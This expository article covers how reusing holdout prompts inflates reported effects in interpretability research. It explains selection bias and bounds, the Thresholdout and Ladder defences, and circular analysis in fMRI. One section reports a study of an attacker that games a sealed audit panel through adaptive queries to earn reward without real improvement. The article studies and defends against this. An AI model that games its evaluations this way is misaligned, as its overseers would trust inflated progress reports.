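# Reused holdouts and pre-registered audits in interpretability research

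## How a feature is found, refined and tested

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes internally. Much of the work consists of claims about single parts of a network, such as the claim that one unit represents French or that one direction controls whether the model refuses a request. A researcher usually reaches such a claim in several rounds. She finds a candidate, tries it on a few dozen examples that she kept out of the search, looks at the failures, adjusts the candidate and tries again. If she uses the same examples in every round and then reports the last result as a test, the result tends to look better than it should, because she used those examples to choose the final candidate.

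### Features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and has causal relevance to it. In most studies the structure is a direction, a single neuron, or a unit that a second network has learned. A unit that becomes active whenever the text contains a question predicts the concept, but to meet the definition, changing the unit must also change what the model does with questions. Barez and colleagues caution that even then, the model may represent the same concept in other places that nobody has found.

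Single neurons are often poor candidates for features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which works as long as each feature is rarely active. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo this. An SAE is a small network that learns to represent one layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a very large dictionary, and to reconstruct the activations from those units. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that inserting a 16-million-unit dictionary into GPT-4 degraded its language modelling to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute. They also note that many researchers call the units "latents" because "feature"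 already has too many meanings.

The SAE's units have no names at first. To name one, a person or another language model reads the texts on which the unit is most active and writes down what they have in common. This is a weak basis for a claim because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the method produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions. In one experiment on BERT, an older language model, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

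### Turning a label into a number

Researchers use two interventions to test whether a feature causally affects a model's output. Ablation removes the feature's contribution while the model is running, and steering adds to or amplifies it. In both cases, the researcher compares the model's output with and without the change. The effect size is how much a measured outcome differs between the two.

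Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives a small example of ablation in GPT-2 small. The prompts follow the pattern "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. Some SAE units respond strongly to one particular name. Ablating such units reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 on its raw scoring scale, compared with an average preference of 3.73 in the intact model. With fifteen of them ablated together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, so the units contribute to the behaviour but the model can do without them. Munigety calls a feature a "candidate" if it merely correlates with a concept, and a "finding" if removing or amplifying it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction.

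The effect of steering a unit can change with the strength used. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a unit in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from its top-activating texts. Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strong positive setting, the rate was zero. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The standard protocol, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe it, labels a unit from its top-activating texts and then steers it once at a typical strength, so the conclusion about this unit would have depended on the strength chosen.

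### One refinement loop

A holdout is a set of examples that the researcher keeps out of the first search for a feature and then uses to check the feature. Refinement means changing the candidate feature, its label, its threshold or its test after seeing a result.

A researcher has found an SAE unit in layer 12 of a model that seems to stand for "question". She writes 40 new prompts, 20 questions and 20 statements, and strips the final punctuation mark from each. She counts how many questions push the unit's activation above a threshold and how many statements leave it below. She then removes the unit and measures the ablation effect, which is how many percentage points the probability of a question mark as the next token falls, averaged over the questions.

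| Round | What she changes after reading the failures | Prompts sorted correctly | Average fall on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 27 of 40 | 8 points |
| 2 | Raises the threshold, since the unit is weakly active on some statements | 30 of 40 | 8 points |
| 3 | Switches to a similar unit in layer 14 | 33 of 40 | 12 points |
| 4 | Narrows the label to "questions that open with a question word" | 36 of 40 | 14 points |
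| 5 | Drops two awkward prompts | 36 of 38 | 15 points |

She stops here and writes that the feature sorts 95% of held-out prompts correctly and that ablating it lowers the probability of a question mark by 15 percentage points.

The last two rounds raised the effect from 12 points to 15 without any change to the unit or the model. The new label stopped counting the three yes-or-no questions in the set (such as "Is the shop open") as questions. Ablation had done nothing on those three, so the same total fall was averaged over 17 prompts. Two prompts were then dropped. One was "How about that", another question with no effect, which left 16 questions. The other was "What he wants is a rest", a statement on which the unit was active. Every step has a decent reason behind it. The layer 14 unit may really be the better one, and the new label came from noticing that the unit is silent on the yes-or-no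 questions, which may be true of the unit in general. But a fresh batch of prompts would contain its own awkward cases, which nobody would have removed in advance. How far the reported figure drifts from the true one depends on the number of prompts and the number of tries, and can be calculated.

Several groups have automated the loop of proposing, testing and revising explanations. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes explanations for an SAE unit, writes test texts, accepts an explanation if the unit responds as predicted, and rewrites it if the match is partial. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). For each hypothesis, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 matched controls. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics and revises it where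 the scores are weakest.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a revised label beat the original for 79% of 300 features, but this headline win rate doesn't show whether the revisions were better or just won by chance. Each comparison included the original label and up to four revisions. If all five labels had been equally good and noise had picked the winner, a revision would have won 80% of the time. The breakdown for one layer is close to this: the original came top for 20.5% of features and the four revisions for 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20%. Claude 4 Sonnet's revisions won 83% of the time on 60 features, and GPT-4o mini's won 64%, which is less than chance would give with five equally good labels. The same seven metrics were also used both to guide the revisions and to score them. The revisions may still be useful. In one case the original label, "knowledge and understanding expressions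 about technology", missed that the unit responds to informal French, which the revised labels caught.

### How the researcher carries information out of the holdout

In the invented example, the 40 prompts were never used in training, but they still influenced the result through the person who read the failures. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes the same problem in a project on recognising songs in live concert recordings. A developer sees that the recogniser confuses two songs, adds a rhythmic feature, moves a threshold and reruns the test. The test labels have now changed the system, even though it was never trained on them. Leakage is any route by which information from the test examples reaches whatever is being tested, including the researcher's own choices.

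The most obvious of these choices is which layer or unit to use. A model has a dozen or more layers, and an SAE has thousands of units at each, so a neighbouring layer or unit nearly always does slightly better on a given set of 40 prompts. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) avoided choosing a layer by its results, reading activations only at the tool's default layer and accepting that other layers might have given different results.

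Dropping awkward prompts changes the test rather than the candidate feature. Meiklejohn's equivalent example is excluding unusually short tracks after they have lowered a metric. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists hand-picked examples among the field's common pitfalls and recommends using random or complete slices of data and reporting the negative cases.

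A reworded label is harder to spot, because the new wording is often more accurate than the old. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical bars before the analysis, because a claim that misses such a bar cannot be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The wording of a test can change in the same way. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, to read whether a model was about to answer "walk" or "drive". As a check, Jo first had the oracle read the answer at the point where the model was already writing it. When asked what answer the model was going to give, the oracle succeeded on 2 of 16 responses. It succeeded on 7 with a second wording and on 11 with a third, which named the two options. That was just over the bar of roughly 10 that Jo had set before comparing the questions. Jo reports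 all three figures and presents the sensitivity to wording as a finding, whereas reporting only the 11 would have hidden the two wordings that missed the bar.

Results can also depend on the metric. Lan and colleagues note that switching between raw scores and probabilities can reverse the ranking of which components matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the outcome of activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activations with those from another prompt, can depend on both the metric and how they corrupt the prompt. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a behaviour partly reflect the researcher's choice of method, and varies seven such choices together. Sometimes changing the metric is clearly right. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors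 of repetitive text did not flag outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal, so they added a measure of variety. Such a correction improves later measurements, but the outputs that prompted it are no longer independent evidence for the new measure's results.

When to stop refining is also a choice. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) revises its hypotheses until all criteria pass or refinement ends, and a person who stops once the score looks acceptable follows much the same rule. The more often someone measures a noisy score, the more chances it has to meet a threshold.

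These choices multiply, so three layers, three thresholds, three wordings and two metrics make 54 versions of one test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) stresses that researchers can run into this problem without fishing for a result, because each choice can look reasonable on its own. Meiklejohn observes that deleting the score, starting a new branch of the code or asking a different AI agent to repeat the run does not remove the information from the candidate's history.

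### Discovery, refinement and audit

A study like this can use data for three purposes. Discovery data are used to find the candidate feature, and consist of the text that the SAE was trained on and the top examples that suggested a label. Refinement data are the prompts whose failures the researcher reads and acts on. An audit set consists of fresh examples, fixed in number beforehand. She scores them once, after all refinement has ended, against a pass rule she has already written down. A dated public record of such a plan is a pre-registration. In the invented example, the 40 prompts were at best an audit set in round 1. From round 2 on they were refinement data, but they were still called held-out in the write-up.

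The change of status applies only to one claim and any claims derived from it. The same 40 prompts could still test an unrelated feature, as long as nothing about that feature came from looking at them. Fresh examples also have to be separate from the old ones in the way that matters for the claim. Meiklejohn's first split put each pair of performances on only one side, but a single performance could belong to two pairs and so appear on both sides. Forty new prompts that reused the old sentence templates with different nouns would have a similar defect.

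Jo's study includes an audit, though of a scoring rule rather than a feature. The rule was a set of text patterns meant to detect which answer a model had committed to. After an adversarial check, Jo tried it on 32 fresh cases, and it disagreed with human labels on 62.5% of them. Jo discarded the rule and used a language model to score instead, on the condition that it reach 95% agreement, a threshold set before the scoring. The language model agreed on 62 of 64 cases that had not been used to tune its instructions.

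Small studies tend to merge refinement and audit, mostly for practical reasons. Prompts are scarce when one person writes them by hand. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran all their steering sweeps on six hand-picked prompts, with eight further held-out prompts to see whether the effects carried over. Reusing the six made sense for comparing settings, but it doesn't justify using the same prompts to report how well the best setting performs. Researchers also can't use the examples they set aside for an audit to find out what is going wrong, a limitation Meiklejohn feels keenly with a limited number of concerts.

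A researcher working alone has no colleague to keep the prompts hidden from her, and she remembers the ones she wrote. All of Munigety's experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, so running a sixth or seventh variant takes minutes, while writing forty good new prompts may take an afternoon. Sharkey and colleagues find that interpretability papers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they also partly blame the time and mental labour that validation requires.

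## How much a reused holdout inflates an effect

A researcher who reports the best of several versions of a feature can estimate fairly well how much the holdout overstates its effect if she fixed the versions in advance. If she chose each version based on the previous one's holdout result, the overstatement can be much larger and is harder to calculate.

### Twenty variants with the same true effect

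Suppose a researcher has 20 variants of a feature, which differ in layer, threshold or wording. Ablating any one of them lowers a score by 0.10 on average across all the prompts she could have written. The effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and she measures every variant on the same 40 prompts. An average over 40 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or 0.079. The measured effect of a single variant would therefore usually fall between 0.02 and 0.18, and would be right on average.

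Each reading is the true effect plus an error that averages zero. Because all 20 true effects are equal, the variant with the highest reading is the one with the largest error. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87. Multiplying this by the standard error gives 0.15, so the highest reading averages about 0.25, two and a half times the true effect. On 40 fresh prompts, the same variant's reading would average 0.10.

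This is selection bias, which Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, define as the average difference between the reported value and the value expected from the same analysis on new data. An ordinary significance test does not detect it. If all 20 variants had no effect, the best would still show a measured effect of about 0.15, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a one-sided test at the 5% level.

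But variants of one feature are rarely independent. A unit with its threshold at 0.5 and the same unit with its threshold at 0.6 will do well or badly on mostly the same prompts. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the variance in each error is common to all 20. The common part raises or lowers every reading together, so it doesn't affect which variant scores highest. Only the remaining quarter of the variance matters. Its standard deviation is half that of the full error, so the inflation is halved too, and the best variant reads about 0.17.

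*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of overlap among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6.

The table shows the average measured effect of the best-scoring variant when every variant has a true effect of 0.10. The row for 54 variants covers the combinations of layers, thresholds, wordings and metrics described earlier.

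| Variants tried | 40 prompts, independent errors | 40 prompts, errors correlated at 0.75 | 400 prompts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 54 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

### The general bound

For k variants, n prompts and a per-prompt standard deviation of σ, the average inflation is at most σ√(2 ln k / n). To prove this, let s be the standard error σ/√n, M the largest of the k errors, and E[·] the average. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] for any λ > 0. The right side is at most the sum of E[exp(λ × error)] over all k errors, which is k·exp(λ²s²/2) for normal errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λs²/2. This bound is tightest at λ = √(2 ln k)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln k). The proof doesn't assume that the errors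 are independent, so the bound also holds for correlated variants.

With 20 variants and 40 prompts, the bound is 0.19, somewhat above the 0.15 calculated directly. The bound depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of variants. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it, while going from 20 variants to 400 raises it by only about 40%.

Russo and Zou generalize the bound by replacing ln k with the mutual information between the choice of what to report and the measurement errors. This is zero when the choice is independent of the errors and at most ln k when there are k options. They use it to show that a choice can depend heavily on the data without causing bias. For example, picking the biomarker with the highest variance doesn't inflate its measured mean if the data are normally distributed, because the errors in the mean and variance are then independent. Picking a unit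 because it sorts prompts well, then reporting its ablation effect on the same prompts, is an intermediate case, where the inflation depends on whether the prompts that happen to sort well also tend to show large ablation effects.

### When some variants really are better

The example pessimistically assumes that refinement achieved nothing. Suppose instead that one of the 20 variants has a true effect of 0.30 and the others stay at 0.10. With 40 prompts and independent errors, the better variant has the highest measured effect about 73% of the time. The highest measured effect averages about 0.315, close to the best variant's true effect. But in the other 27% of cases the researcher chooses a variant whose true effect is 0.10, so the true effect of the variant she reports averages about 0.25.

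*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of marketing experiments, names these differences. The "selective" winner's curse, about 0.07 here, is the difference between the reading and the true value of the chosen option. The "global" winner's curse, about 0.015, uses the true value of the best option instead. The gap between the two is the regret, or what she loses by sometimes choosing the wrong option. The selective figure is the relevant one for an interpretability paper, because the paper makes a claim about the feature it reports.

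If the better variant's true effect were 0.50, it would win almost every time and its measured effect would need almost no correction. In Russo and Zou's simulations with 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real signal, the bias shrank as that signal grew. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations of two-option experiments that the uncorrected estimate did best when the true difference was large, while a form of sample splitting was better at removing the bias when the options were similar. Choosing on one half of the data and measuring on the other removes selection bias altogether, but it leaves fewer examples for each step, so the estimate is less precise and the choice may be worse. A large true difference makes the correction unnecessary, but the researcher doesn't know beforehand whether the true difference is large, and a large observed difference on 40 prompts may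 itself be due to selection.

### Why adaptive choice is worse than a fixed list

So far, the researcher has written down all her variants before looking at the holdout. In the refinement loop, she creates the fourth variant because of how the third did on the holdout. The study of valid inference in this situation is called adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that correcting for many tests is easy when all the hypotheses are known and independent of the holdout. The usual corrections fail when earlier results have shaped the hypotheses, because there is no longer a fixed list to count.

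The count has to include the variants the researcher would have tried if earlier results had been different. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst with data on 2,000 genes and three measures of weight change, who looks at some averages, settles on one measure, drops half the genes and computes 1,000 correlations. Since the data could have led him to any gene and any measure, the relevant number is 6,000. Mania and colleagues count the possibilities for someone who sees only a score after each round. A holdout of 40 prompts has 41 possible scores, so after four rounds there are 41⁴, or about 2.8 million, possible sequences of scores, each of which could lead to a different fifth variant. With 2.8 million variants, the bound above rises to 0.43. This is an upper limit, since no researcher has that many distinct plans, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

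An analyst who chooses adaptively can also add up many small pieces of luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predicted labels and see how well those labels match a hidden set. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. The sets she keeps agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages.

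With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would score a little over 52%, while the majority vote would score about 57%. With 1,600 submissions, the best single score would still be below 53%, but the vote would reach about 64%. All of these submissions would do no better than guessing on new data. In general, the error for a fixed list of k submissions scored on n labels grows like √(log k / n), whereas an adaptive strategy of this kind can make it grow like √(k/n).

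Refining a feature is a milder form of reuse. A researcher might raise a threshold because that fixes two of the 40 holdout prompts, then narrow a label because that fixes three more. These changes will also help on new prompts if they reflect how the unit works, but to the extent that they only fit the 40, their gains add up on the holdout and don't carry over. The worst case is rare in practice, and large image-classification benchmarks have remained useful despite years of reuse, but a holdout of 40 prompts is much easier to overfit than one of 50,000 images.

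### An accuracy of 63% on random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested a common procedure on data in which the attributes were unrelated to the label. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label in both halves, and kept the attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and both exceeded one standard error in magnitude. The analyst then predicted the label by an equally weighted vote of the kept attributes with the strongest training correlations.

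No classifier can do better than 50% accuracy on such data. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but only about 50% on a fresh set. The holdout score seemed to confirm the training result because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

The size of the error depends on the selection rule. About 5% of random attributes, or roughly 500 out of 10,000, pass the check on both halves. Each of these alone would classify about 50.6% of the holdout correctly, but a vote of all 500 classifies about 63% correctly. If the analyst had instead tested 10,000 fixed classifiers and reported the best, that classifier would have scored only about 52%.

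The checking step looks like good practice because it discards any attribute that fails to replicate. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have solved the problem, because it would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the final classifier.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set, including reading every example, but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. It works as follows:

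1. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times that the analyst may be caught overfitting. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
2. The analyst submits a query, which can be any rule that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly. The algorithm averages the values over the training set and over the holdout.
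3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, to which the algorithm adds fresh noise for each query, it returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, takes one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

For example, if a classifier scores 90% on the training set and 89% on the holdout, the analyst receives 90%. She could already compute that from the training set, so she learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If another classifier scores 95% on the training set and 80% on the holdout, she receives something like 81% and has one fewer warning left.

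The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single holdout example, which limits how far an analyst can exploit the holdout's quirks in later queries. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the threshold meant its reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04. Dwork and colleagues also ran a version in which 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout can prevent overfitting without blocking all discoveries.

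The formal guarantee allows very many queries, as long as few of them overfit, but it requires a lot of data. For 20 queries, answers within 0.1 of the truth, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires a holdout of about 1.1 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires. That experiment still had 10,000 holdout examples, 250 times as many as the researcher with 40 prompts has.

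### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, has the narrower purpose of telling a contestant how good her best submission is so far, which is all she needs to know. It gives her a new score only when a submission improves on that best one.

The operator chooses a step size, say 0.05. When a submission arrives, the Ladder computes its error rate on the holdout and compares it with the best error rate released so far. If the new rate is lower by more than the step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and releases the rounded value, which becomes the new best. Otherwise, the Ladder repeats the old best. Suppose the best so far is 0.30. Submissions with error rates of 0.29 and 0.45 would both get the answer 0.30, while one with an error rate of 0.24 would get 0.25.

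This works because error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.05 the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the contestant makes. A short list of which submissions improved the score, and to what value, describes everything she has learned. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the released score grows at most like the cube root of log(kn)/n. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

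Because a good step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also provide a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example, and releases a new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. In the invented example of the question feature, raising the threshold took the number of correctly sorted prompts from 27 to 30 out of 40. If the change fixed three prompts and broke none, the gain is 0.075 and its standard error is about 0.042, so the Ladder would release the new score. If it fixed seven and broke four, the gain is the same but the standard error is about 0.083, so the Ladder would repeat the old score. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because the usual theory behind the test fails for adaptive submissions.

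They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm in ordinary use. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the majority-vote attack, where its scores stayed within the error expected from chance while Kaggle's scores became badly wrong.

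The protection assumes that each contestant has one continuous history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A new branch of a project or a second AI agent counts as another account if it keeps its own record of best scores.

### A sealed audit under attack

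Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several of these defences. They propose rewarding a learning agent for real improvement, measured by how far its loss falls on a hidden panel of examples. The loss penalises giving the right answer a low probability and is capped at about 4.6. They tested whether an attacker who sees only the released scores can earn the reward without improving.

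The attacker made 8,000 queries against a panel of 200 examples, and Mittal and Gupta repeated the attack with 20 random seeds. They measured the overfitting gap, which is the fall in loss on the reused panel minus the fall in loss on fresh examples. A gap of zero means the panel measured progress accurately, while a gap of 3 means the apparent improvement was 3 units larger than the real one.

| How the panel released scores | Average gap | Seeds in which the gap exceeded 1.64 |
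|---|---|---|
| Exact score for every query | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The threshold of 1.64 is the paper's upper limit on the gap that chance should produce with a fixed set of 8,000 candidates, 200 examples and a 5% chance of error. The gap with exact scores is about twice as large, so picking the best of 8,000 prepared candidates would not explain it. The attacker must have used earlier answers to build later queries.

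Fresh subsamples count as a successful defence by this standard, but a gap of 1.37 is still large on a scale that ends at 4.6. The zeros are more reassuring, although they probably mean that the attacker's steps were too small to be detected, so it could not build on them. Genuine improvements of the same size would presumably have gone undetected too.

The attack also depended on panel size, succeeding with every seed on panels of up to 800 examples and with none on panels of 3,200 or more. Mittal and Gupta note that it worked only in a simplified setting, where the attacker targeted a single cell of a grid puzzle, and that the full-scale version stayed below the threshold. In a more direct test, they trained a model on a panel of 24 examples. The model improved by 2.39 on the panel but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples.

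### A researcher who reads the failures

All of these mechanisms limit how much information about the holdout reaches the person or program doing the refining. This is easy when a script does the scoring, because the script can return only a single number. But in the refinement loop, the researcher reads the failed prompts, so rounding the score makes no difference.

A researcher who reads the failures learns far more than one who sees only the score. A score on 40 prompts has 41 possible values, but there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible patterns of passes and failures. Dwork and colleagues show that if the feedback so far can take a certain number of values, the chance that the next analysis is misleading can be multiplied by up to that number. A large enough holdout can absorb a factor of 41, but with 40 prompts a factor of a trillion makes the guarantee meaningless. She also sees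 the wording of each prompt, which suggests repairs that a list of passes and failures would not.

The mechanisms also depend on the test staying the same. The researcher with the question feature changed it twice, by narrowing her label and by dropping two prompts, neither of which a leaderboard contestant could do.

Yet reading failures is often how a researcher finds out what a unit does. Thresholdout allows for this by leaving the training set open. The equivalent for a feature study is to read every failure on one set of prompts and keep a second set hidden behind a script or with a colleague. This is fairly easy in automated loops, since a program has no access to the hidden prompts unless someone provides it. A researcher who writes her own prompts needs someone else to write the second set, or she can draw it at random from a source she hasn't read. If she needs only one trustworthy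 figure at the end, she can skip the Ladder and score the hidden set once. Doing so left no gap in Mittal and Gupta's experiment either.

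## What brain imaging and image classification learned from reused test data

Researchers in two older fields have examined how much harm reused data does in practice, with very different results. In one survey of brain-imaging studies, about half the studies had used the same data to choose their effects and to measure them, and many of the reported correlations were implausibly high. In image classification, researchers tuned models against the same test images for most of a decade, yet the ranking of the models hardly changed on a new set of images.

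### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, with between 40,000 and 500,000 in a single image. Many studies in the 2000s looked for links between brain activity and personal traits such as anxiety. Researchers would scan one or two dozen volunteers during a task, give them a questionnaire about the trait, and look for voxels that were most active in the people who scored highest.

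Brain imaging researchers often computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, and then reported the average or highest correlation among those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" because the same data are used both to select the voxels and to measure the effect in them. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) call it the nonindependence error in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*.

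Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the correlations were so high. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. Reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, is rarely above 0.8 for personality questionnaires and is about 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect underlying relationship would therefore give an expected correlation of √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75. Yet one study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region, and another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

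They collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, asked the researchers how they had calculated them, and received replies about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these (53%), the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation from the same data. In another 10, they had selected voxels by how each person's brain responded to the task, without using the trait scores, a method that doesn't cause this bias.

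To show how strong the bias can be, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels whose activity correlated positively with the trait scores at p < 0.01, which with 10 people requires a correlation of at least 0.72. About 100 voxels pass by chance in each experiment. These voxels all resemble the trait scores, but the rest of their noise differs, so averaging their activity cancels much of that noise and brings the correlation close to 1. The majority-vote attack on leaderboards works the same way.

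The error can also create false contrasts between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men, so selection had inflated only the men's figure. A second region, chosen for its correlation in women, gave 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. Similarly, if a researcher picks a feature for its large effect on 40 questions and then measures it on fresh statements as a control, selection inflates only the figure for questions, and the feature looks more specific to questions than it is.

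Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 papers (14%) gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular result and some of the distortions may be small.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used one of their own examples to show how a circular analysis can exaggerate a real effect and invent another. Volunteers in the scanner saw pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement task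 with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without the test half, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the judgement task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still significantly better than chance.

In another example, they simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, then tested for a difference between A and B in the same data. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but did so in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region had been selected partly because noise made their response to A look higher. Selection can therefore bias a later test of a different comparison if the two comparisons share some noise.

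Circular analysis can also happen gradually. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between looking at their data and running tests over several months, until they lose track of which came first. Something similar happens when a researcher refines a feature. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also counts removing outliers and dividing the data into subgroups as circular when the result guides the choice. In the invented example of the question feature, the researcher did both when she dropped two prompts and narrowed her label.

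### The critics' replies

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argue that the criticised studies didn't use a two-step procedure. A researcher who tests every voxel, with a threshold strict enough for the number of tests, can validly conclude that the voxels that pass have a real correlation with the trait. The correlation reported afterwards only describes those voxels. On this view, the studies were meant to find where in the brain an effect occurs, and overestimating its size doesn't invalidate that finding.

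Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, agree that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation exists, but they found that researchers had also relied on its size. For example, a 2005 article by Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute said that activity in one brain region explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. Only the 74% figure came from a circular analysis. Similarly, an interpretability researcher's claim that ablating a unit has some effect may hold up despite how the unit was selected, while the claim that ablating it lowers the probability by 15 points may not.

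Lieberman and colleagues also point out that noise alone would rarely produce a correlation of 0.8 in a study with 18 participants, the average for the surveyed studies. Vul and colleagues reply that correlations that high came from smaller studies, which had 12 participants on average and never more than 16.

The two sides disagree most about how large the inflation was. Lieberman and colleagues estimate it at about 0.12, the difference between the average circular and average independent correlations in the survey. Vul and colleagues reject the comparison because inflation varies from study to study with sample size, threshold and the true effect. They knew of only one direct reanalysis, in which Poldrack and Mumford selected voxels with one part of the data and measured the correlation with another. The correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, reducing the variation explained from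 66% to 31%. A single reanalysis can't establish the average inflation, but unlike the 0.12 estimate, it compares the same effect before and after the correction.

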